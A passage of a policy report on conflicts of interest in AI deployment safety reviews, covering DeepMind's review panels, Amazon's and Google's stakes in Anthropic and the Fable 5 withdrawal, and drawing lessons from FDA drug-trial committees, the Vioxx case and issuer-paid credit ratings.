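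Google ended the talks in April 2021. Singh (2021) reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that DeepMind's work would instead go before an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives. Google had an understandable commercial reason to refuse, since few companies would pay for a laboratory and then put its most valuable research beyond their reach. Executives can also stop a product more easily than outsiders. But these executives would be judging research that Google hoped to sell, and Google decided their pay and promotion.

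In 2019, Google also appointed eight outsiders to a council for its wider AI work, but dissolved it about a week later after a controversy over one member's social views, according to IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*.

### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind's health unit made a much more serious attempt at outside review. The unit worked with British public hospitals, and its main product was Streams, an app that alerts clinicians when a patient's blood results or vital signs look abnormal. When DeepMind launched the unit in February 2016, it announced a panel of independent reviewers. The first annual report by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) listed nine members, including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet.

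Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote that DeepMind had picked people "who could be angry and critical" and given them full access to its work. The panel could ask any question and reach its own conclusions. It published a second annual report in 2018, and DeepMind replied publicly to both reports.

The reviewers were willing to criticise DeepMind's owner. In 2018, according to MacSurfer, they feared that DeepMind's hold on data could eventually "drive monopolistic profits" for Alphabet, Google's parent company. They also warned that if the public believed Google was getting patient data, this belief would be hard to dispel and could delay useful research, according to IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*.

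That November, DeepMind announced that it was handing the health unit to Google, and Research Professional News reported that the panel would close. A DeepMind spokesperson said the panel had governed a British entity and was unlikely to suit a global effort. This reason is coherent, but the reviewers lost their role just as the closer tie to Google that had worried them came about. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, panel members had already questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. The complaint about access is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's claim to have opened up all its work.

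The hospitals had a stronger position than the reviewers, whose panel could apparently be closed without their agreement. Google needed the hospitals to agree to the transfer. Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google* reported that the transfer took longer than planned, partly because the companies had to renegotiate contracts and data-sharing agreements with the hospitals.

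An owner's promise of independent review therefore offers little protection unless somebody outside the company can enforce it. A panel like this one can still find problems and publish reports that remain available after it closes. But a deployment safety review may have to oppose the owner over a valuable launch, and the owner can reorganise the unit before the dispute is settled. OpenAI would find it harder to escape its commitments to two state attorneys general by reorganising.

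### What Amazon and Google have in Anthropic

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes the main terms from Anthropic's final prospectus, the document that describes the shares to buyers.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Money invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion, including $10 billion at the share sale |
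| Value of the stake at the sale price | About $161 billion | About $147 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending on the partner's computing | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | About $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Competing models | Nova | Gemini |

Both companies hold Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one. If they sell it to an unrelated buyer, it generally becomes ordinary voting stock. Amazon also holds convertible notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if converted, but it can't convert them while its stake is above 12%. Amazon can waive this limit, so it gives Anthropic little protection.

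The two investors also sell Claude. From January to September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue from customers who bought Claude through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee, up from 11% in 2023. Microsoft also bought Anthropic shares in November, so it is now an investor in both OpenAI and one of OpenAI's main rivals. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the three companies as "simultaneously" its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warns that the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to anticipate or mitigate.

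Some of the investors' money depends on Anthropic's results. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reports that contracts Anthropic filed in October let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Amazon's funding depends on how much chip capacity arrives. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether a delay of a few months would put any of Google's money at risk.

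### Who approves an Anthropic release

Anthropic reviews its models under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. Under the 2025 version, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May. The published list of changes (Anthropic, 2026) doesn't show who now approves a release, but none of the changes gives investors a part in the decision or moves it outside the company, so Anthropic's own executives probably still make it.

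The rewritten policy requires Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body of outside trustees, has been able to request an external review of these reports. It can also approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. This control over reviewers improves on OpenAI's rule, which lets the company decide whether to consult outside experts at all. But requesting a review does not let the trust stop a release, and a report on deployed models may reach the reviewers only after the public has the model.

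The trust's main power is over the board of directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, four of the seven. The founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If the chief executive rushed out an unsafe model, the trust could replace directors, who oversee the chief executive, but this would be slower than a veto on the release.

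In early October 2026, directors elected by the trust didn't hold a majority on Anthropic's board. The forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the trust's fourth seat empty. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties, so the vacancy gave the deciding vote to the executive whom the directors were supposed to oversee.

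The trustees are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other three trustees in October as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity, Richard Fontaine, who heads a security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. A fifth seat was vacant because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left in August to take a senior job at Anthropic. A reasonable outsider might ask whether trustees who hope for such a job would confront the company, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was lenient as a trustee.

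None of the four is known mainly for work in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" and concluded that the founders could overrule it if the employees sided with them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to walk out, backed by a job offer from Microsoft, to reverse the directors' decision. Anthropic's founders and staff apparently have a formal way to do something similar.

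The Swiss magazine Bilanz criticised the trust for secrecy in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its share-sale documents, which partly answers the complaint.

### Rights that don't need a vote

Investors can gain influence through contracts as well as shares. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff used the agency's power to demand internal documents and found that the cloud companies had gained shares in the developers' equity and revenue, and certain "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights".

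These rights affect a safety review differently. A partner with a right of consultation can comment before the developer acts, and one with a control right may be able to block certain decisions. Exclusivity limits who else the developer can deal with. According to Tech Monitor's account of the report, the developers also had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud, and the partners shared sensitive financial and technical data. The technical data could help a partner find a dangerous fault, but also build a competing model.

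A right of consultation is the hardest to judge from outside. An investor could use it to warn about a flaw or to press for an earlier launch, and neither would appear in a record of votes. The FTC staff were studying competition, and their findings don't establish that any investor used its rights in a safety decision. The summary also combines three partnerships, so Amazon and Google may not have had every right that Microsoft had. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) describes the report's significance as uncertain after the change of administration in Washington.

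Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same partnerships under merger law and stopped none of them. In 2024 it decided that Anthropic's British business was too small for the merger rules to apply to Amazon's investment, and that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not acquired control. These decisions predate Anthropic's much larger 2026 contracts. They also don't rule out commercial pressure, because a supplier can lack influence in the legal sense and still be a company that the developer can't risk upsetting.

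### Whether dependence has changed a release

Keeping Amazon and Google off the review stops them from stalling a rival model or trading approvals, just as keeping Microsoft off OpenAI's safety committee does. Having several suppliers also helps, because if Google threatened to withhold computing over a launch, Anthropic could move some work to Amazon, though not quickly for the largest models. But both suppliers usually gain when Claude sells well, so competition between them does little to reduce the pressure to release.

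The cloud contracts also shift some of that pressure to Anthropic, which must pay the minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly, its commitments to Amazon and Google come to about $2.3 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so the two contracts would take about two-fifths of it. If a new model is late, Anthropic still owes Amazon and Google the minimum payments. Its own executives, who probably make the release decision, therefore have a strong reason to want the model on sale.

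Anthropic could still afford a short delay. Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that the company had $131 billion on hand, enough to cover those two contracts for more than four and a half years if it paid for nothing else. But he put its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times as much, so deciding never to sell a model would be a much harder test of its independence than delaying one for six weeks.

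In April 2026 Anthropic passed up sales by restricting access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. It judged the model too dangerous for the general public and gave it first to 12 partner organisations for defensive work. Amazon and Google would have earned more from a general release, at least in the short run. But Amazon and Microsoft were among the 12 partners, so the restriction hurt them less than other customers. Dependence on investors didn't force a general release in this case, but that is weak evidence about what would happen if Anthropic were short of money.

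Amazon had a more direct effect on a release two months later. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for general use. Amazon's researchers found a way round the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, which he did that day. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline that evening and restored them on 1 July.

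Amazon was not the only cause. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials, and the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable's launch.

People also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic (2026) later reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was disproportionate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access.

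Amazon had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic by then and stood to lose from the withdrawal, which gave it a reason to stay silent. But hackers might attack its cloud customers, and it sold models that competed with Claude, which could have given it reasons to speak. Its motives aren't known. Jassy may not have expected his remarks to lead to a ban, and nobody has reported that Amazon threatened to withhold money or computing.

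Amazon did not need a vote to influence the release because it had skilled testers and a chief executive who could reach the treasury secretary. But its warning came after the launch, when Anthropic could no longer fix the problem quietly. If Amazon's researchers had tested the finished safeguards a week earlier, which also would not have required a vote, Anthropic could have repaired the flaw or argued that it was minor before anyone depended on the model.

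There is no public case in which Amazon or Google used its money, chips or marketplace to hurry or block an Anthropic release. This is only modest evidence that dependence has no effect, because it can affect decisions even when the investor says nothing. Anthropic's executives already know the revenue targets in Google's contract and the size of next month's computing bill.

Since the Fable dispute, the investors have also begun helping to write the standards. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners on an industry-wide scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how many areas that capability covers, how easily an attacker could weaponize the jailbreak, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's findings about Fable are a good reason to include its experts. But Amazon,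 Google and Microsoft all resell Claude and release their own models, so each would benefit from a scale that rates few jailbreaks as severe.

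## Drug trials and drug approval: sponsors, monitoring committees and expert panels

A company that wants to sell a new drug, which regulators call the sponsor, usually designs and pays for its trials. The sponsor wants a good result for much the same reasons that an AI developer and its investors want a launch, and medicine has had decades longer to work out what role such a company should have. During a trial, the sponsor may appoint a data monitoring committee of outside experts, who see the interim results and can advise stopping the trial. Afterwards, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the sponsor may sell the drug. It sometimes asks an advisory committee of outside experts to vote first.

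### Why sponsors stay away from interim results

In many large trials, half the patients take the new drug and half take an older drug or a dummy pill, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. Researchers call interim results unblinded if they reveal how the two groups compare. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) recommends that only the trial's monitoring committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see such results. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is a draft replacement that has not taken effect, so the 2006 guidance remains current.

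Excluding the sponsor mainly guards against bias that even an honest sponsor couldn't avoid. A trial can last for years, and the sponsor may have to change it along the way, for instance by dropping a group of patients or measuring a different outcome. If it knows which choice would make the drug look better, it can't set that knowledge aside, and nobody can work out afterwards how much the knowledge affected the choice. The FDA calls this "unavoidable, but unmeasurable bias". An employee who knows the results might also reveal them unintentionally through a facial expression.

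The sponsor knows useful things about the drug and the trial, so the FDA suggests splitting the committee's meetings. In an open session, the sponsor's staff can explain their plans, answer questions and look at combined figures for all patients. They then leave, and the committee compares the two groups in a closed session. According to Cytel's *The FDA's New Draft Guidance on DMCs*, before 2006 sponsors quite often tried to appoint their own employees to the committee, or to have them attend without a vote but with access to the unblinded results. Taking away the vote would not prevent the harm, which comes from the sponsor learning those results.

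The FDA acknowledges that trial monitoring committees are rarely, if ever, fully independent, since the sponsor usually chooses the members, pays them and defines their task. It recommends that members have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor. Hogan Lovells noted that the FDA's 2024 draft guidance would also rule out such relationships with the sponsor's direct competitors. Under that standard, a cloud company that is an AI developer's commercial partner and has its own AI models would be unsuitable both because of its financial ties to the developer and because it is a competitor.

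The monitoring committee usually only advises, and the sponsor decides whether to stop the trial. Formally, the committee has less power than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release. But a sponsor that ignores its committee still needs the FDA to approve the drug, and the FDA recommends that sponsors send it all of the committee's safety recommendations.

### The Vioxx trial

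Merck's VIGOR trial shows how a monitoring committee can work when its chair has ties to the sponsor. In 1999 Merck enrolled about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis to compare its new painkiller, Vioxx, with an older one, naproxen. It hoped to show that Vioxx caused fewer ulcers and less bleeding in the stomach and gut, and it succeeded.

On 18 November 1999 the committee discussed "excess deaths and cardiovascular adverse experiences" among patients taking Vioxx. The quotation comes from *Most Recent Vioxx Study Shows Merck Will Need More Than Courtroom Theatrics* (2005), on a website for people who were suing Merck. NPR's *Timeline* (2007) reported that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The committee let the trial continue, which was defensible in some respects because the trial had no placebo group and naproxen might have been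 protecting its users' hearts, though there was little evidence that it did.

The committee's members were worried about the heart problems and wanted a separate analysis of them. Merck resisted, preferring to wait and pool the results with those of other Vioxx studies. The chair, Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital, pressed for an immediate analysis. According to NPR, he and Merck then agreed to count only heart problems reported by 10 February 2000, at least a month before the last patient left the trial.

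On 7 February, Weinblatt stated on a form that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock. On 15 February he agreed to a new consulting contract with the company. The FDA's later guidance advises against appointing someone with such ties. Weinblatt told NPR that he had always used his independent medical judgment. His known conduct partly supports him, because he pushed Merck to do something it didn't want to do. The cut-off date is harder to assess, because a chair with no ties to Merck might have insisted on counting every heart attack or might have accepted the same compromise. Thomas Schnitzer, a co-author of the journal article on the trial, told Pharm Exec that the committee itself had chosen the date.

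The date mattered because three patients on Vioxx had heart attacks after it. The article on the trial, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000, reported 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. Including the missing three, there were 20 on Vioxx, five times as many as on naproxen. In 2005, the journal's editors published an "expression of concern" about the omission. Merck replied that the article was fair and accurate and that the three heart attacks had happened after a predetermined date, according to a news report carried by the law firm Beasley Allen.

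The FDA received the results of the VIGOR trial in June 2000, but Vioxx's label didn't change until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another study showed that it increased heart risks. Merck's board hired a former judge to investigate, and he concluded that Merck's managers had "acted with integrity". The inquiry took 20 months and cost Merck about $21 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. Its findings would have carried more weight if someone else had commissioned it.

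The committee's lack of heart expertise may have done as much damage as its chair's finances. A published reply to the BMJ article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* defended the committee's members as well-qualified rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, "a fitting line-up" for a trial about the gut. But the unexpected danger was to the heart, and the list includes no heart specialist. A company reviewing an AI model could make a similar mistake by choosing reviewers who know only the dangers it expects.

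Even a flawed monitoring committee was probably better than none. Merck also tested Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) found that by April 2001, Merck's own analysis of two of these trials showed that patients on Vioxx died at about three times the rate of those on a placebo. Merck did not give this analysis to the FDA promptly, and the safety update it sent that July made the danger look smaller by counting only deaths during treatment, 29 on Vioxx and 17 on the placebo. When the FDA asked questions, Merck revealed that one of the trials had no monitoring committee. In VIGOR, someone outside the company had at least seen the deaths and asked for an analysis.

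### How experts with conflicts of interest vote

In 2005 an FDA advisory committee considered the risks of Vioxx and two similar painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues (2006) cite this meeting in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, then ask whether such votes are typical.

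A study of transcripts from 221 expert panel meetings held from 2001 to 2004 found that at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members' appearances ended in their withdrawal from the meeting. For 76 meetings about particular drugs, the researchers could compare conflicts with votes on one yes-or-no question per meeting. Excluding the votes of everyone with a conflict would have made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have changed which side won at any of them.

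Individual members with ties to a competitor of the sponsor were 20% more likely than others to vote for the sponsor's drug. Members with ties to the sponsor itself were, if anything, less likely to vote for it, though the difference was not significant. The FDA took this as evidence that members don't vote for their own financial interests. It then paid a consultancy to extend the analysis to early 2008, and Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) reached the same conclusion in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*. Lurie and colleagues offered another explanation, that people who work with any drug company may come to see the whole industry's products more favourably.

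Pham-Kanter (2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. She also separated members with ties only to the sponsor from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. She reports odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of a favourable vote with the odds for members who had no ties. The last column below converts these ratios into percentages by assuming that members without ties would split evenly.

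| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lurie's team could compare members tied to the sponsor with other members at only 11 meetings. Their estimate ranged from members with sponsor ties being 61% less likely to 39% more likely to favour the drug. Pham-Kanter found a rise from 50% to 60%, a relative increase of 20%, which is well within that range, so Lurie's data could not have ruled it out. Lurie's team also don't appear to have separated exclusive ties to the sponsor from mixed ones, which would have diluted any effect of exclusive ties.

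They also addressed different questions. An individual can be biased without changing the result, especially when most of the panel agrees. But Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* reports that in one set of six votes on cancer drugs, removing the members with conflict-of-interest waivers would have reversed one result.

A link between payments and votes doesn't prove that money changes votes, because a company may hire experts who already like its drug. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, an economic study of FDA advisory committees, found that conflicts were weakly linked to votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but to votes against approval under a broader one. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration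 Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. The evidence was clearer for members of the public who testified. Those with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of speaking in the drug's favour.

Pham-Kanter's distinction is useful for judging AI partners. In 2021 Microsoft resembled a committee member tied only to the sponsor, because it depended on OpenAI's models and had no comparable stake in a rival. It now also owns shares in Anthropic and makes its own models, which may reduce its bias towards OpenAI, but it could still be biased towards releasing AI models in general. A doctor who advises several drug companies could also lose one client more easily than Microsoft could write off its OpenAI stake, which is worth more than $100 billion.

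### The 2025 policy on industry employees

PharmTech reported that on 17 April 2025 then FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced limits on company employees serving as official members of advisory committees. Employees could still attend and present their views. The FDA also allowed exceptions where the law requires an industry member, or where only a company employee has the necessary scientific expertise.

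The policy changed less than the announcement suggested. According to BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*, industry representatives on these committees already had no vote, and a 1997 law appears to require an industry representative on many of the newer committees. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, told BioSpace that the harder problem was the scientific members' ties to industry, which the policy didn't address. Industry representatives can explain practical difficulties, such as shortages or manufacturing problems, that the sponsor often can't raise unless a member asks.

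Makary wanted patients and caregivers to have a larger role instead, but they may have less obvious conflicts of their own. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review, and the representative often didn't mention the group at the meeting. The study did not test whether these ties affected votes.

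Makary has since left. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported in July 2026 that an acting commissioner had reversed some of his policies, though it isn't clear whether this was one of them. That month an advisory committee considered whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with supporters of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest beforehand. The panel included experts who promoted peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). It narrowly backed wider use of four of them despite a lack of solid evidence (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Whoever appoints a panel can therefore influence its verdict even if no company employees sit on it.

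### Deadlines and industry fees

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees towards the cost of reviewing their applications. In return, the agency promises to decide most of them by a set deadline. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and a missed deadline doesn't mean automatic approval. But if the agency misses too many deadlines, it could endanger its next agreement with the industry, so reviewers have a reason to finish on time.

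In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

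FDA staff objected that the data used by Carpenter's team contained errors, and found no significant difference when they repeated the analysis with the agency's own records. Carpenter's team corrected the data and stood by their main conclusion. A larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. The deadline may not cause these problems, because difficult drugs may both take longer to review and be more dangerous. The bunching of approvals is solid evidence that deadlines change when reviewers decide, but the evidence that deadlines make the decisions worse is only suggestive.

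In an AI company, the launch date serves as the deadline, and the people who set it often have sales targets. Reviewers who want one more test then have to ask for a delay, but they can approve the launch without justifying it. The company could reverse this fairly easily by waiting until the review is over to announce a date, or by letting reviewers set the date.

### Whether disclosure helps

Requiring people with conflicts to disclose their interests is a milder remedy than excluding them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers briefly saw a jar of coins from a distance, guessed its value, and earned more if they were accurate. Each had an adviser who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate, but others earned more if it was high. Only some of the volunteers whose advisers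 gained from high guesses were told how their adviser was paid.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the volunteer didn't know how they were paid and about $24 when the volunteer did. Volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They guessed less accurately than volunteers who didn't know, and their advisers earned more. The researchers suggested that disclosure made advisers feel freer to exaggerate, because the volunteer had been warned, and gave them a reason to, because they expected the volunteer to discount their advice.

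In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict chose to avoid it more often than those who would not.

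These were short games for small sums, and FDA officials who read disclosure forms have more experience than the students who played. But the FDA's own record also suggests that disclosure does little unless someone acts on it. Lurie and colleagues found that after the agency tightened its disclosure rules in 2002, panel members gave far more detail about their ties, but the rates of conflict and withdrawal hardly changed. Gentilini and colleagues cite several studies that suggest conflicts became less common after a 2007 law restricted the waivers that let members with conflicts take part.

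Disclosure may be even less useful for a verdict on an AI model. The volunteers could at least lower their guesses by a few dollars, but a user who learns that Microsoft profits from a model it helped approve can't make the model safer.

### What carries over to AI

A deployment safety review could easily copy the open and closed sessions of a monitoring committee. The commercial partner would explain how its customers use the model, report its own testers' findings and answer questions, then leave before the reviewers discussed their verdict.

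Blinding is harder for AI developers to copy because they need test results to fix their models. A drug doesn't change during a trial, so its sponsor can wait for the results. A developer could still leave a few tests to outsiders who keep the questions secret until the model is finished, so that the developer can't train the model to pass them.

Independence probably matters more in reviewing an AI model than in a drug trial, because a reviewer with a stake in the outcome has far more room for argument. VIGOR's committee could count deaths and heart attacks in two similar groups of patients. Merck and its critics agreed on what a heart attack was, but still argued for years over the cut-off date for counting them. Reviewers of an unreleased AI model mostly have test scores, which they must interpret without any agreement on how much risk is too much.

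Letting a monitoring committee only advise is also less dangerous when the FDA reviews the evidence. Merck had to show VIGOR's results to an agency that could refuse approval or demand a warning, though the agency took 22 months to get one onto the label. American law gives no agency the same duty to examine the evidence on an AI model and decide whether to approve it before sale. If the experts who review a model can only advise, the companies that profit from its release make the final decision.

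AI companies have one advantage over drug companies, which is that they can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on their own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This is a reasonable argument for reviewing models more quickly when their likely faults are minor and easy to notice. Withdrawal doesn't help once people have copied an open-weight model, or once a model has given someone working instructions for a weapon.

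## Credit ratings: agencies paid by issuers and owned by investors

A company that sells bonds can often choose who rates them, whereas a drug company seeking US approval can't go to another regulator if the FDA rejects its drug. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the bond's seller, or issuer, is to repay. The best grade is AAA, followed by AA, A and BBB. Anything below BBB is considered speculative, or junk. Three agencies dominate the business: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

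John Moody published the first such grades in 1909, in a book about railroad bonds. They had no legal force and mostly reflected public information. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that investors still demanded a higher return on bonds that Moody graded lower than the market had. Ratings now have legal consequences too. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) notes that many pension funds can hold only investment-grade bonds (BBB or better), and that insurers' capital requirements depend on the ratings of their investments. A rating can therefore determine whether an issuer has access to a market, much as a deployment safety review can for an AI developer. Most of the people who rely on the rating never see the evidence behind it.

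### How issuers came to pay and to choose

Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Under this issuer-pays model, anyone can read a rating for free, but the agency earns its money from companies that borrow more cheaply when their ratings are high.

When issuers pay for ratings, they can also shop for the agency with the most favourable opinion. Even if every agency is honest, the highest of several ratings is likely to be too high. Similarly, a rule that lets either of two reviewers approve a release favours the more optimistic reviewer.

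Shopping for a rating was easiest with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO is a pool of loans and bonds that a bank divides into slices. The top slice has first claim on the pool's income, so it gets the best rating. Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft on CDO ratings describes how the bank arranging a CDO could run the agency's software before asking for a rating. If the bank and the agency then couldn't agree on the assumptions, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

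The evidence on how much ratings shopping took place is mixed. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if their issuers had avoided a second, less favourable opinion. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. It also found that agencies raised their ratings above what their models supported when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. If so, an issuer may not need to switch agencies to get a higher rating.

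An AI developer that hires outside assessors could shop in the same way. Doing this with a commercial partner would be harder. OpenAI, for example, could not have replaced Microsoft on the joint board by paying a small fee.

### What changed when S&P started charging issuers

Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher before S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose, and the difference disappeared.

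The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up a whole category. It reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. The effect is modest, but the comparison is unusually clean because a change in the economy or in a company's finances should have affected both agencies' ratings. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This suggests that the ratings rose because issuers were paying, rather than because S&P revised its methods in 1974 for some other reason.

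An agency paid by investors can also be biased, because an investor who already owns a bond loses money if the agency downgrades it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the client who paid for them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably tell when a rating was wrong. Business customers who paid for an AI safety review might likewise want an early release of a model they had already built products around.

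### Where the analysts departed from their model

An agency paid by issuers has a motive to be lenient, and it can act on that motive if its analysts have discretion over ratings. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs using data from one of the top agencies. The agency's model calculated how much of each CDO deserved a AAA rating, and analysts could then adjust the result. Griffin and Tang compared the model's figure with the final AAA share to measure how much the analysts had added or taken away.

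In the 2009 draft, which covers CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, 84% of the adjustments were upward, and the average adjustment raised the AAA share by 12.1 percentage points. Analysts raised the AAA share most for the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, from the model's 42.6% to 69.4%, and added almost nothing for the fifth with the highest.

The experience of a CDO's managers and protections such as insurance did not explain the analysts' adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Analysts may have good reasons to overrule a model, since they can know things about a deal that it leaves out. But if such knowledge had been behind the adjustments, the CDOs they favoured should have held up at least as well as the others.

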